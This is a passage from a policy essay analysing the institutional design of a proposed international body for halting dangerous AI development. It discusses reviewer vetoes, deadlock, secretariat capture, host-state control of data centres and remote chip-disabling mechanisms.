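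If the panel needs unanimity, either rival can block an application. In a hypothetical case, the American reviewer wrongly blocks 20% of sound Chinese applications, the Chinese reviewer does the same to American ones, and neither blocks applications from their own country. Each country then loses 20% of its sound applications. If both reviewers treat third countries as they treat each other, and block independently, a sound Brazilian application fails 36% of the time because it has to get past both reviewers. The pattern would hold for other block rates. Two rival vetoes can therefore hurt third countries more than the rivals, which each have a reviewer on the panel who can bargain for them.

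The seriousness of a deadlock depends on what the body is for. Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of more capable AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly for decades. For that purpose, a panel that stalls is less dangerous than one that approves too much. If the body is instead meant to let useful work go ahead under supervision, the same deadlock would be a breakdown, and companies would press their governments to leave.

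A deadline with a default outcome would help, but either default carries a risk. If silence counts as approval, as on the ITU's fast route, an understaffed panel might let a dangerous run through. If silence counts as refusal, any reviewer could block a run without explaining why. Requiring written reasons within a fixed time would at least leave a record for others to check, although those reasons might have to stay secret along with the code.

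### Does the secretariat matter?

A sceptic could reply that this attention to reviewers and file clerks is misplaced, because the American and Chinese governments would keep control anyway. Under the MIRI draft, each can veto the secretariat's decisions, receives all its information, and runs its own checks with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues say they centralise only the few functions that need it. A Chinese director-general could not approve a forbidden Chinese run without the American inspector's signature, and could not hide one from American satellites.

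Physical possession of the data centres matters even more. The draft leaves large ones where they are, often in private hands, and foreign inspectors can work there only as long as the host government lets them. If Beijing expelled the inspectors, it would still have the chips, the power supply and the engineers, and even a body with a perfectly neutral staff could only report the expulsion. A member that withdrew would also keep its chips, so the draft allows the Council to limit chip production to prevent a departing member from having a large stockpile ready.

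Technology might eventually weaken the host's advantage. The draft mentions on-chip mechanisms that could disable the chips remotely, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable state. But the Council would control these mechanisms and needs consensus to act, so neither the United States nor China could use them against the other.

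The sceptic is mostly right about the two founders. A captured secretariat could annoy either of them and slow it down, but it could not get a dangerous run past the other's inspector. The argument is weaker for delay, because a founder can veto what the staff have done but can't use the veto to make them open a file. It is weaker still for the other members, who have no veto and no inspector at the site and see only what the director-general chooses to show them.

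Those members might be able to influence only the secretariat. They would have no vote on the director-general, so a government such as Brazil's would gain little by campaigning for the post. It might gain more by having a competent national in the office that decides whether an application is complete.
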